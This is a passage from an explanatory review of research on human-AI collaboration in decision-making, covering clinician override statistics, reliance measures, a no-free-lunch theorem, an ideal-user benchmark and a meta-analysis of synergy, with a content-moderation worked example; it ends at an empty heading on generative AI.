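On the knee scans, the radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, a net of −36. They also dropped 11 right answers that the AI shared and only one shared error, so the right side of the condition is 11 − 1 = 10. Because −36 is below 10, they did worse than the AI, by 46 of 1,548 decisions. They switched to the AI's answer correctly 46 times and wrongly 21 times, a net of 25. Because 25 is above 10, they beat their own unaided score by 15 decisions, or one percentage point.

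For the colorectal lesions, right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 954 − 251 = 703, and right switches outnumbered wrong ones by 827 − 540 = 287. Where the endoscopists and the AI had agreed, the endoscopists abandoned 173 right answers and 245 wrong ones, so the right side of the inequality is 173 − 245 = −72. Both margins are well above it. Out of 10,580 decisions, the assisted endoscopists got 775 more right than the AI alone and 359 more than they did unaided.

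In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right. In all three successes, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found when they pooled laboratory experiments. Part of the reason is that clinicians who mostly keep their first answers end up close to their unaided score, so a small improvement produces synergy if they started ahead of the AI but falls short of the AI's score if they started behind.

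The counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures lost to the AI mainly because they relied on it too little. They corrected only 16% to 41% of their own errors when the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the clinicians in their data still kept between 85% and 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

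No set of counts can confirm or refute the condition. These datasets can only show which term decided each result, and that evidence is limited. Five of the seven experiments used a simulated AI. The counts pool decisions from many clinicians and cases, and no experiment changed the AI's accuracy while keeping the task and the clinicians the same. Some margins are also small. Clinicians judging inflammatory lesions missed synergy by 21 of 4,480 decisions. The largest gain, nine points on spinal X-rays, comes from a study in which, according to the paper, seven orthopaedists read 12 images. That would make 84 decisions, but the table of counts has 288, so the same people may have judged the same images several times.

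Even in the colorectal experiment, the assisted endoscopists' advantage over the AI depends on how the AI is scored, though their advantage over unaided endoscopists does not. The experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), used a real tool whose diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next. In about 1,500 of the 10,584 decisions, the endoscopist reported that the AI was uncertain or that they had not noticed a clear output. The AI's accuracy was 73% with all of these counted as errors and 85% with them excluded. If the AI had been forced to guess in those cases and had guessed right half the time, it would have scored about 80%, level with the assisted endoscopists. More than half of the AI's "wrong" answers were missing answers, so in some of the 954 correct overrides,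 the endoscopist had no AI advice to reject.

### Appropriate reliance and synergy

Perfect reliance on an AI produces synergy as long as each side is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance more loosely, as accepting right advice more often than rejecting it, P(011) > P(010), and resisting wrong advice more often than accepting it, P(101) > P(100). Under that definition, neither appropriate reliance nor synergy guarantees the other.

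Suppose the moderator accepts right advice on 80 of the 150 posts, instead of 70, and still keeps 60 of the 100 right answers. Both are majorities, so the moderator relies on the AI appropriately, but the final score is 700 + 60 + 80 = 840, still below the AI's 850. Appropriate reliance depends on accepting more of the AI's right answers than the moderator rejects, here 80 against 70. To beat the AI, the moderator must keep more of their own right answers than the number of right AI answers they reject, and here 60 is less than 70. Whether the moderator can do this depends on how many posts of each sort there are as well as on how the moderator handles them.

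Readers cannot tell whether the team beat the AI from a study that reports only the two reliance ratios. In the clinical data, clinicians judging ulcerative colitis corrected 34% of their errors after right advice and kept 78% of their right answers after wrong advice. For inflammatory lesions, the figures were 34% and 85%. Reliance was therefore no better for ulcerative colitis, yet only that dataset showed synergy. Clinicians were right and the AI wrong in 635 of the ulcerative colitis decisions, and the reverse was true in 519. For inflammatory lesions, the numbers were 397 and 534.

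### Why no fixed rule guarantees synergy

To avoid depending on the moderator's judgement, a company might combine the two opinions with a fixed rule, such as following whichever side is more confident. Such a rule can do worse than either the moderator or the AI alone, even if both have calibrated confidence. An AI's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the posts it gives an 80% chance of breaking the rules do break them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that such situations exist for every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, unless the rule essentially always follows the same side.

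Their proof gives a recipe for building such situations, and 17 posts are enough to show how it works:

| Posts | Truth | Moderator's probability of a violation | AI's probability of a violation | Answer of the more confident side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Allowed | 40% | 80% | Violation (wrong) |
| 2 | Violation | 40% | 100% | Violation (right) |
| 12 | Violation | 100% | 80% | Violation (right) |

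The moderator cannot tell the first three posts from the next two. Two of those five are violations, so estimating a 40% chance of a violation for each is calibrated. The AI cannot tell the first three from the last twelve, and 12 of those 15 are violations, so an estimate of 80% is calibrated too. The moderator alone is right on 15 posts, the AI alone on 14, and the rule on 14. If we add 17 similar posts with the roles exchanged, the moderator and the AI are each right on 29 of the 34 posts, and the rule on only 28.

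The rule fails because calibration describes each side by itself. The AI's 80% is correct on average, but when the moderator gives 40% to the same post, the true chance of a violation is zero. Peng and colleagues point out that the rule can fail even when one side is 95% confident. Only complete certainty prevents this, because no other opinion can then change the probability. They suggest leaving almost every decision to one side and having the other correct only obvious errors.

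The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so synergy is still possible. It applies to a fixed rule that uses only the two probabilities and has to work in every situation. A company with records of both opinions and the right answers could learn that a post is allowed whenever neither side is certain, and would then get all 34 right. The moderator can also read the post, and may know from experience that the AI misses sarcasm. The proof covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by the share that are right. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate side.

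The colorectal experiment shows how confidence can help. Endoscopists were right in 85% of their unaided diagnoses when their confidence was very high and 64% when it was very low. The AI showed no confidence score, but they judged its confidence from cues such as how steadily it displayed the same diagnosis. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% if its confidence seemed very low. Those impressions were informative, since the AI was right 91% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. Relying on such cues could fail with another AI or other lesions.

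### Synergy as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should treat synergy as evidence of reliability and stop treating it as the standard. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient cannot check a diagnosis, but may be justified in accepting it if the doctor and the AI together form such a process. Past synergy is one sign that they do. Other signs include tests on new patients, staff training and monitoring after software updates.

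On this view, reliability does not require synergy. A doctor who always follows an AI that never makes mistakes is perfectly reliable, but there is no synergy because the two together cannot do better than the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings using a well-tested tool. The examiner and the tool nearly always agree, so combining them barely improves on the better of the two, but a court can still rely on the result. Synergy does not guarantee reliability either, since a poor moderator and a poor AI can achieve it and still often be wrong.

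Both points are convincing, but it is less clear that synergy is good evidence of reliability. Assisted clinicians were right in 80.3% of decisions about inflammatory lesions, without synergy, and in 80.2% of decisions about colorectal lesions, with synergy. Patients in the two experiments therefore had almost the same chance of a correct diagnosis. If a patient knows how accurate the assisted clinicians are, the AI's separate score adds little reason to believe them. Ferrario and colleagues reply, in effect, that past synergy shows that either side alone would have been less reliable. That is a reason for the hospital to keep pairing clinicians with the AI, but it doesn't show whether a patient should accept their diagnosis.

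Synergy might still mean that people catch the AI's errors, which would matter if an update made the AI worse. The same two datasets give little support for this. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians without synergy kept 85% of their right answers, and the clinicians with synergy kept 64%. A hospital that wants to know how well its doctors resist bad advice should count how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.

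There is also a problem of timing. Synergy can be calculated only after the right answers are known, so it cannot tell a doctor whom to believe about the next patient. Ferrario and colleagues accept this, and want hospitals to report how stable the gain is over time and what it costs. They propose a measure of net gain:

net gain = (error rate of the better of human and AI − error rate of the assisted human) − λ × cost

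Here λ is the smallest improvement the institution will accept for each unit of cost. In the ulcerative colitis experiment, assistance cut the error rate from 17.4% for clinicians alone to 15.8%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. If using the AI took an extra minute per case and a hospital demanded two points per minute, the net gain would be −0.4 points. A hospital that demanded only one point per minute would count the same result as a success, so the net gain means little unless the hospital reports its λ.

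The formula applies only where synergy already exists. A company that must keep a moderator in charge and has achieved only augmentation therefore cannot use it to judge whether the gain is worth the cost.

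## Comparing people with an ideal user of the same advice

On the 1,000 flagged posts, the assisted moderator scores two points below the AI, which looks like under-reliance. But 90 of the moderator's 170 wrong final answers match a wrong label from the AI, while 80 come from rejecting a right one, which looks more like over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman attribute the same contradiction in published experiments to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. They instead compare people with an ideal user who has the same information and so cannot always know which advice is wrong.

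### The baseline and the benchmark

The ideal user sees the post, the moderator's first answer and the AI's label, and must choose one of the two answers. This user knows how often each side is right on each kind of post, and chooses the answer with the higher expected score. Suppose the AI handles slang badly:

| Posts on which the two disagree | Number | Moderator right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
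| With slang | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Without slang | 170 | 36 | 134 |
| Total | 250 | 100 | 150 |

The ideal user keeps the moderator's answer on posts with slang and takes the AI's on the rest. That gives 64 + 134 = 198 right answers, and the 700 posts that the moderator and the AI both get right bring the total to 898. The ideal user still accepts 36 wrong AI labels on posts without slang. Each would count as over-reliance if judged case by case, but the ideal user has no way to tell those posts from the ones without slang that the AI labels correctly, so accepting the labels is the best decision available.

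The framework rests on four quantities:

- Reliance level, γ = P(final answer matches the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's first answer)
- Rational baseline, R₀ = the expected score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher
- Rational benchmark, R = the expected score of the ideal user
- Value of combining, Δ = R − R₀

Here the baseline is 0.850, the benchmark is 0.898 and the value of combining is 0.048. The ideal user follows the AI in 170 of the 250 disagreements, a reliance level of 68%. The moderator follows it in 110, or 44%.

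This leads to a second definition of over-reliance, which is following advice more often than the ideal user would. Under-reliance is following it less often, so the moderator under-relies. These terms describe a person's overall rate of following advice and do not classify single decisions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and other papers still use the case-by-case definition, so readers have to check which one a paper means.

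If the ideal user cannot recognise slang, and knowing which side called the post a violation does not help show who is right, all 250 disagreements look alike. The AI is right in 60% of them, so the best policy is to follow it every time, which scores 0.850. The benchmark then equals the baseline, and combining the two answers gains nothing. The moderator and the AI still err on different posts, but that helps only if something indicates which of them is wrong.

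### Two kinds of loss

The moderator falls 68 posts short of the benchmark. To divide up this shortfall, the framework calculates how well an ideal user would do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the moderator does. Such a user accepts the AI's answer first where its advantage is greatest. At 44%, that means taking its label on 110 of the 170 posts without slang and keeping the moderator's answer on the other 60 and on all 80 posts with slang. The expected number of right answers is

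700 + (110 × 134/170) + (60 × 36/170) + 64 ≈ 863.4

If Rᵐ is this user's score and B is the score that people actually achieve, the two losses are:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ = (0.8980 − 0.8634) ÷ 0.048 ≈ 0.72
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ = (0.8634 − 0.8300) ÷ 0.048 ≈ 0.70

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. The two losses add up to 1.42, and any total above 1 means that people scored below the baseline. A total below 1 would have meant synergy, because people would have kept part of the value of combining their judgment with the AI's.

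The framework measures both losses in points scored because the distance from the ideal reliance level can mislead. If the moderator and the AI were each right in half of each kind of disagreement, following the AI 10% of the time would score the same as following it 90% of the time. The score can also give more weight to harmful errors, such as leaving up a threat.

The two losses may need different remedies. Someone who follows the AI too rarely may need to learn how accurate it is, while someone who follows it in the wrong cases needs help recognising where it fails. But the reliance loss does not show how much the first remedy would achieve by itself. If the moderator followed the AI in 68% of disagreements, chosen at random, the score would be 834, only four posts higher than now. Recovering the full 35 posts of reliance loss also requires perfect discrimination. According to the paper,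 a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

### Three experiments reanalysed

The paper applied these measures to data from three published experiments. In the first (Lai and Tan, 2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of help from an AI. The AI alone did better than the assisted participants, and even the ideal user scored only slightly higher than the AI alone. Participants' own judgements added so little to the AI's that the experiment was poorly suited to finding synergy, whatever explanations participants saw.

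In Lai and Tan's study, participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlights of the words that influenced its predictions, though the two conditions had similar reliance losses. The paper suggests that the accuracy figure helped participants judge when to follow the AI. That is possible, but the figure was the same for every review, so participants would have had to weigh it against their own confidence about each one.

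The second experiment, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Assisted participants achieved synergy in every condition, but their gain was only a small part of the ideal user's. Explanations had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from poor discrimination, so participants would have gained little from trusting the AI less overall and much more from knowing which of its answers to doubt.

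In the third study, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others gave their own answer first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought how often they followed the AI closer to the ideal, without helping them choose which predictions to follow. The group that saw the prediction immediately also had a slightly higher baseline, so its similar raw score was worse relative to what was possible.

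Assisted participants did better than people working alone when they gave a probability of re-arrest, but the two groups did about equally well when they gave a yes-or-no answer. An experiment that recorded only yes-or-no answers could therefore have missed this benefit.

### More reliance without better discrimination

If an AI is right more than half the time on yes-or-no questions, people can raise their accuracy by following it more often, even if they have no idea when it is right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the expected accuracy of someone who follows a share *A* of the AI's answers at random and reverses the rest:

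expected accuracy = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following half of its answers gives 50% accuracy and following 80% gives 62%. An explanation that merely makes the AI more persuasive could produce that 12-point rise. The gain is real, but it can never take such a person above the AI's own 70%.

Two interventions can also produce the same accuracy in opposite ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow this AI half the time and are right half the time. One explanation lowers their rate of following to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both bring accuracy to 60%. In 100 decisions, people given the first explanation follow 30 right answers and reverse the other 40 right ones and all 30 wrong ones. People given the second follow 60 right answers and all 30 wrong ones, and reverse the other 10 right ones.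 The first group tells right answers from wrong ones as well as its 30% rate of following allows, and the second does so as badly as its 90% rate allows.

Schoeffer and colleagues found that participants in an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) followed the AI's advice in a way that was close to random. The AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations followed it 86% of the time and reached 61.5% accuracy, while those who saw interactive explanations followed it 88% of the time and reached 60.7%. Choosing at random when to follow the AI, at the same rates, would give about 63% accuracy in both cases. Participants overrode the AI's right answers more than twice as often as its wrong ones.

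To compare experiments, the paper also scores the quality of reliance from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst possible accuracy at a given rate of following the AI and 1 is the best. Participants with static explanations scored 0.29, and people in the baseline condition of another experiment scored 0.53. Part of that gap arises because the two groups followed the AI at different rates. By the paper's formulas, someone who followed the AI at random would score about 0.33 at the first group's rate and 0.43 at the second's. Comparing each group with random following is therefore more informative. The first group's accuracy was about one point lower than random following would produce, and the second group's was about eight points higher.

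In a small experiment, a participant can beat the AI by luck. Suppose an AI is wrong on three of ten questions, and a participant follows it on nine and reverses one at random. The participant beats the AI if the reversed answer was wrong, which happens 30% of the time. More questions do not always remove the problem. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 questions and a participant reverses five of its answers at random, the participant still has about a 31% chance of beating it. A high score by one participant, or by a few, is therefore weak evidence of synergy.

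People who reverse the AI's answers too often cannot beat it. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 answers, anyone who reverses 20 or more must reverse at least 10 right ones, which cancels any gain from correcting the 10 wrong ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues also define over-reliance by overall rate, but they count every case and compare the rate of following with the AI's accuracy. The moderator's final answers match the AI's on 86% of posts, and the AI is right on 85%, so by this definition the moderator slightly over-relies. By the ideal-user definition the moderator under-relies, because that definition leaves out the 750 posts on which the two already agreed. The disagreements are the relevant cases for deciding whether to encourage the moderator to follow the AI more.

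### Experiments that leave out part of the problem

Researchers can compare people with an ideal user only if participants had the information that such a user would need. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that most experiments on AI advice do not give participants this information.

Suppose a moderator knows only that the AI correctly labels 85% of posts that break the rules and 85% of posts that don't. If half of all flagged posts break the rules, a "violation" label is right 85% of the time. If only 100 in 1,000 do, the AI labels 85 of those and 135 of the other 900 as violations, so the label is right just 39% of the time. A moderator who doesn't know how common violations are therefore can't work out whether to follow the label.

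The moderator also needs to know how the researchers score decisions. If the chance of a violation is 39%, leaving the post up is more likely to be correct. But if leaving up a violation does twice the harm of removing an innocent post, removal is better whenever the chance of a violation exceeds one third. Researchers who pay for correct answers but then analyse harm would count sensible decisions, such as leaving this post up, as mistakes.

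Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021, of which 39 evaluated people's decisions. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions, such as over-reliance. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, seven in every condition and three in some conditions. Four others reported too little to tell whether they did. Only seven studies analysed decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants. Some studies gave participants misleading information, most often by stating the AI's accuracy on test data and then showing them cases on which its accuracy differed.

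When participants do have the necessary information, researchers can look for more specific causes of a poor decision. Hullman and colleagues list four: a moderator may start with a wrong idea of how common violations are, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose badly given what they believe. To tell these apart, researchers usually have to ask participants for more than a decision, such as the probability of a violation. Participants may also misunderstand the task, which can look like any of the four.

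Much of this research remains valid despite the critique. A randomised experiment can show that AI advice raised accuracy even if nobody knew how common violations were, but it cannot show that the unaided group reasoned badly.

One objection is that professionals know such things from experience, and that spelling everything out makes an experiment less like their work. Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving things vague doesn't recreate a professional's goals and makes participants guess what the researchers want. This is convincing for crowd workers doing an unfamiliar task, but a moderator judging posts from their own platform has prior knowledge that is part of the skill under study. Researchers can account for that knowledge by recording the moderator's answer without AI and giving it to the ideal user as well, as the 2024 framework does.

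### What an AI adds to what people know

Researchers can also use the ideal user to choose between AI systems. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that estimating this user's score takes independent decisions by people and by the AI on a representative set of cases. With those, researchers can calculate what *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls the AI's marginal value:

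marginal value = best score with the person's information and the AI's output − best score with the person's information alone

The marginal value of an AI's output is never negative, because an ideal user can ignore the output. It can be close to zero even when the AI is accurate. If an update teaches the AI to spot threats that every moderator already recognises, its accuracy rises but its marginal value does not. A system can also be worth more in combination with others than by itself. A program that only detects slang may not help on its own to predict whether a post breaks the rules, but it is worth 48 posts to someone who already has the moderator's and the AI's answers.

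Guo, Wu and colleagues, whose group developed the 2024 framework, tested whether this measure predicts which AI helps people more. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), they asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. They disguised two of the six facts about each house, including the year of remodelling, so that participants could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that participants understood. Both were off by about 14% on average. For an ideal user who already had the participants' guesses, the first AI would reduce the error by a further 4.6 percentage points and the second by 2.0.

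Participants' error fell by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second. These falls can exceed the ideal user's because the ideal user starts from a statistically corrected version of the guesses. The first AI's small advantage depended on a new type of explanation, which highlighted the facts that gave the AI information participants lacked. With this explanation, the error fell by 6.9 points for the first AI and 5.3 for the second. Without it, the error fell by about 5.9 points with the first AI and 6.3 with the second, if the three explanation groups count equally in the averages. The measure correctly identified the AI that had more information to add, but participants benefited from that information only when an explanation directed them to it. Guo and colleagues built the information gap into the experiment, which they call a proof of concept.

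They also reanalysed judgements by 5,524 people on whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves. One clue these assisted people underused was a flickering face, which the AI's predictions already reflected better.

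### What the ideal user can see

The benchmark depends on which signals the researchers give the ideal user. The moderator's decisions are the same in every row below:

| What the ideal user can recognise | Benchmark | Ideal reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two answers | 0.850 | 100% | undefined | undefined |
| Whether a post contains slang | 0.898 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
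| Which side is right on every post | 0.950 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the value of combining is zero, so calculating either loss would require dividing by zero. In the second row, the moderator's two problems are about equally serious. In the third, poor discrimination causes twice as much loss as relying too little.

Researchers can end up in the third row by accident. If every post has different text and appears only once in the data, a calculation that treats the sample as the whole population lets the ideal user look up each answer. This overfitting sets a standard that nobody could meet on new posts. The 2024 paper uses the result of such a calculation as an upper bound. Its lower bound comes from grouping similar cases, finding the best choice for each group and testing those choices on data set aside for that purpose.

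The paper's main results for the three experiments use the upper bound. In the moderation example, overfitting inflates the share of the loss attributed to discrimination, as the paper also found with the law school questions, so there is some reason to doubt that discrimination is the main source of loss. But it was still the main source when the paper repeated the analysis with grouped cases.

The opposite error is to give the ideal user less information than the real one has. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier version of the work on information value, acknowledges that it covers only the signals researchers observed. A moderator may also recognise someone's running joke, or feel sure about one post and unsure about the next. The moderator's first answer reflects some of this, but a bare "violation" doesn't record how sure they were.

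The ideal user knows more about the AI's accuracy than any real user could at first. For example, a moderator in the first week with a new AI has no record of how often it is right about slang. Falling short of the benchmark may therefore reflect inexperience more than poor judgement. The forecaster in Byun and Wilder's model is in a similar position.

The 2024 benchmark also restricts the ideal user to the person's first answer or the AI's, but real people can give a different one. As Ferrario and colleagues note, a team choosing among several categories may settle on one that neither side proposed. Even with two options, a person may correct an error that the AI also made, as the endoscopists sometimes did, but this ideal user cannot. The benchmark is therefore an upper limit only when people's final answer is either their first answer or the AI's. The later work on information value removes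 this restriction by letting the ideal user give any answer, such as a house price between the participant's guess and the AI's.

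## Laboratory experiments and their pooled results

Comparing people with an ideal user requires every participant's decision on every case, data that few researchers publish. Most papers report averages for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled such averages from many experiments in the first large meta-analysis of combinations of people and AI.

The reviewers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed citations to and from the studies they accepted. The initial search returned 5,126 papers. To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment in which people and an AI worked on a task together, and report scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It also had to give the number of participants and how widely their scores varied, or enough detail to work these out.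 The 74 papers that qualified contained 106 experiments and 370 results, since many experiments tested several kinds of help or scored performance in several ways. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The experiments scored performance in different units, such as the percentage of right answers or the error in a price estimate. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g:

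g = *c* × (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The factor *c* is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose 50 moderators without AI average 80%, 50 others with AI average 83%, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 6 points. Then g is 0.99 × 3 ÷ 6, or about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the same three-point gain would give a g of only 0.2, so converting g into percentage points requires knowing the standard deviation.

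### Who is better alone

For augmentation, the baseline is people alone. For synergy, it is people or the AI, whichever scored higher in that experiment.

| Results included | Number | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
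| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| With the AI's confidence | 101 | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Without the AI's confidence | 269 | 0.66 | −0.29 |

On average, combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but somewhat worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.39 to −0.07). They were ahead of the AI alone by 0.30, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero.

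The average for synergy combines two opposite results. Human-AI combinations scored 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and 0.46 above people alone when people were better. The AI was better in two thirds of the results, which pulls the average down. With an even split, the average would have been roughly −0.04, so it depends heavily on which tasks and systems researchers chose to study.

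Better judgement about when to overrule the AI may explain some of this split, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but part of it comes from how well people did without the AI. When people were better than the AI, the table's 0.40 and 0.46 measure the same gain and differ only because they come from separate statistical models. When the AI was better, people gained more from its help (0.74) but still did worse than the AI alone, because they started further behind. The gain when people were better does require some ability to tell when the AI is right, since people who switched at random to a weaker AI's answers would have done worse than they did alone.

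The experiment with fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds fits the split. With help from an AI that was 73% accurate, people reached 69% accuracy on the reviews and 90% on the birds. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which reports these figures, also includes a third task, classifying satellite images. People working alone scored about 90% on this task, further ahead of the AI than they were on birds, yet the AI's help made no significant difference to their accuracy. They had little room to improve, but the result still makes the pattern look less consistent.

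The 69% and 90% also appear to come from participants who received more than the AI's answers. For a third of the items, these participants saw a warning about how often the AI was wrong on that type of item, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Without the warnings, the AI's help did not significantly raise overall accuracy on either task. On pictures of two similar kinds of woodpecker, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people with no AI, and the warnings removed that loss. The experiment had about 25 participants per condition and used a simulated AI, which the researchers told participants was 90% accurate. It is better evidence for warning people where an AI tends to be wrong than for the effect of showing them only its answers.

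### Explanations and confidence displays

In the pooled results, neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to augmentation or synergy. Many researchers had hoped that these features would help people rely on an AI more appropriately, but Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving both less attention. This comparison is between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had harder tasks or weaker systems, so an experiment that assigns explanations at random is a better test.

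In 2021, Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In the earlier studies they had criticised, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, which left people little to add. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews, 84% of the book reviews and 65% of the logic questions. People in pilot studies had scored 87%, 85% and 67%, respectively.

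Each condition had about 100 crowd workers. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which took one of three forms:

- reasons for the AI's answer only
- reasons for its answer and for its second choice
- reasons for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low, which the paper calls an adaptive explanation

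The explanations highlighted words or phrases in the reviews, while for law questions they were arguments of one or two sentences that the researchers wrote. Participants learned after each question whether they were right. They earned five cents for each correct review, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%, so accepting every AI recommendation was not enough to earn a bonus.

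On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw reasons for the answer. On all three tasks, no form of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence. On beer reviews and law questions, reasons for the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it by nearly as much when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, these explanations improved accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's errors on those reviews and so learned to be wary of it.

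Explanations can have this effect because they give reasons for the AI's answer whether or not it is right. If the AI wrongly calls a negative beer review positive, highlighting any praise in the review makes the error look reasonable. For the law questions, the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and at the same length as those for the right ones, so participants could not identify a wrong answer by its clumsy argument. This made the test demanding, and explanations that become visibly weaker when the AI is wrong might do better.

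Participants also rarely used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of written accounts from people who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, and another 9% to read faster. The AI's answer and explanation were on the screen from the start, so people could read the case for one answer before considering the question themselves.

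The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but accuracy did not rise. Someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one, and raising doubts only when the AI's confidence is low doesn't expose the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The experiment provides less evidence about confidence displays, because every assisted group saw the AI's confidence. The pooled results are slightly better when confidence is shown (−0.12 against −0.29), but a difference this small could easily be chance.

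### What the average hides

The 370 results vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between results, and that the rest is due to chance in who took part. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If they follow a normal curve, about four in ten are above zero even though the average is negative. The published counts are similar, with synergy in 140 of the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks. A company that knows only the average therefore cannot predict whether its own moderators will fall short of its AI.

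The result for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, is also uncertain. The pooled effect of 0.19 comes from 34 results, and its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. Only the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. The study's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), describes combinations of people and AI as often better than either alone on many creative tasks, and lists summarising social media posts as an example. In one of the experiments on summaries, by Lai and colleagues (2022), people alone did best, averaging 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for people who edited the AI's draft and 4.7 for the AI.

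The type of task may matter mainly because it affects whether people or the AI perform better alone. On creation tasks, human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.52 and the AI alone by 1.07, which suggests people were usually better than the AI. On decision tasks, combinations beat people by 0.65 and the AI by only 0.22, which suggests the AI was usually better. Creation tasks may have looked promising because the AI systems of the time were poor at them.

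Nearly all the experiments also had the person and the AI both work on the whole task, so the meta-analysis is mainly evidence about giving people advice. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), an AI classified the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person, and passed the rest to the person. People scored 67% alone, the AI 75% and the combination 84%. In another, by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The third was the experiment on summaries. The average effect across the three was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it remained unclear whether dividing the work is generally better.

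Most of the systems were also older than today's language models. Results for synergy improved with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in the first half of 2023, so one might have expected newer AI to bring synergy.

### Results with generative AI

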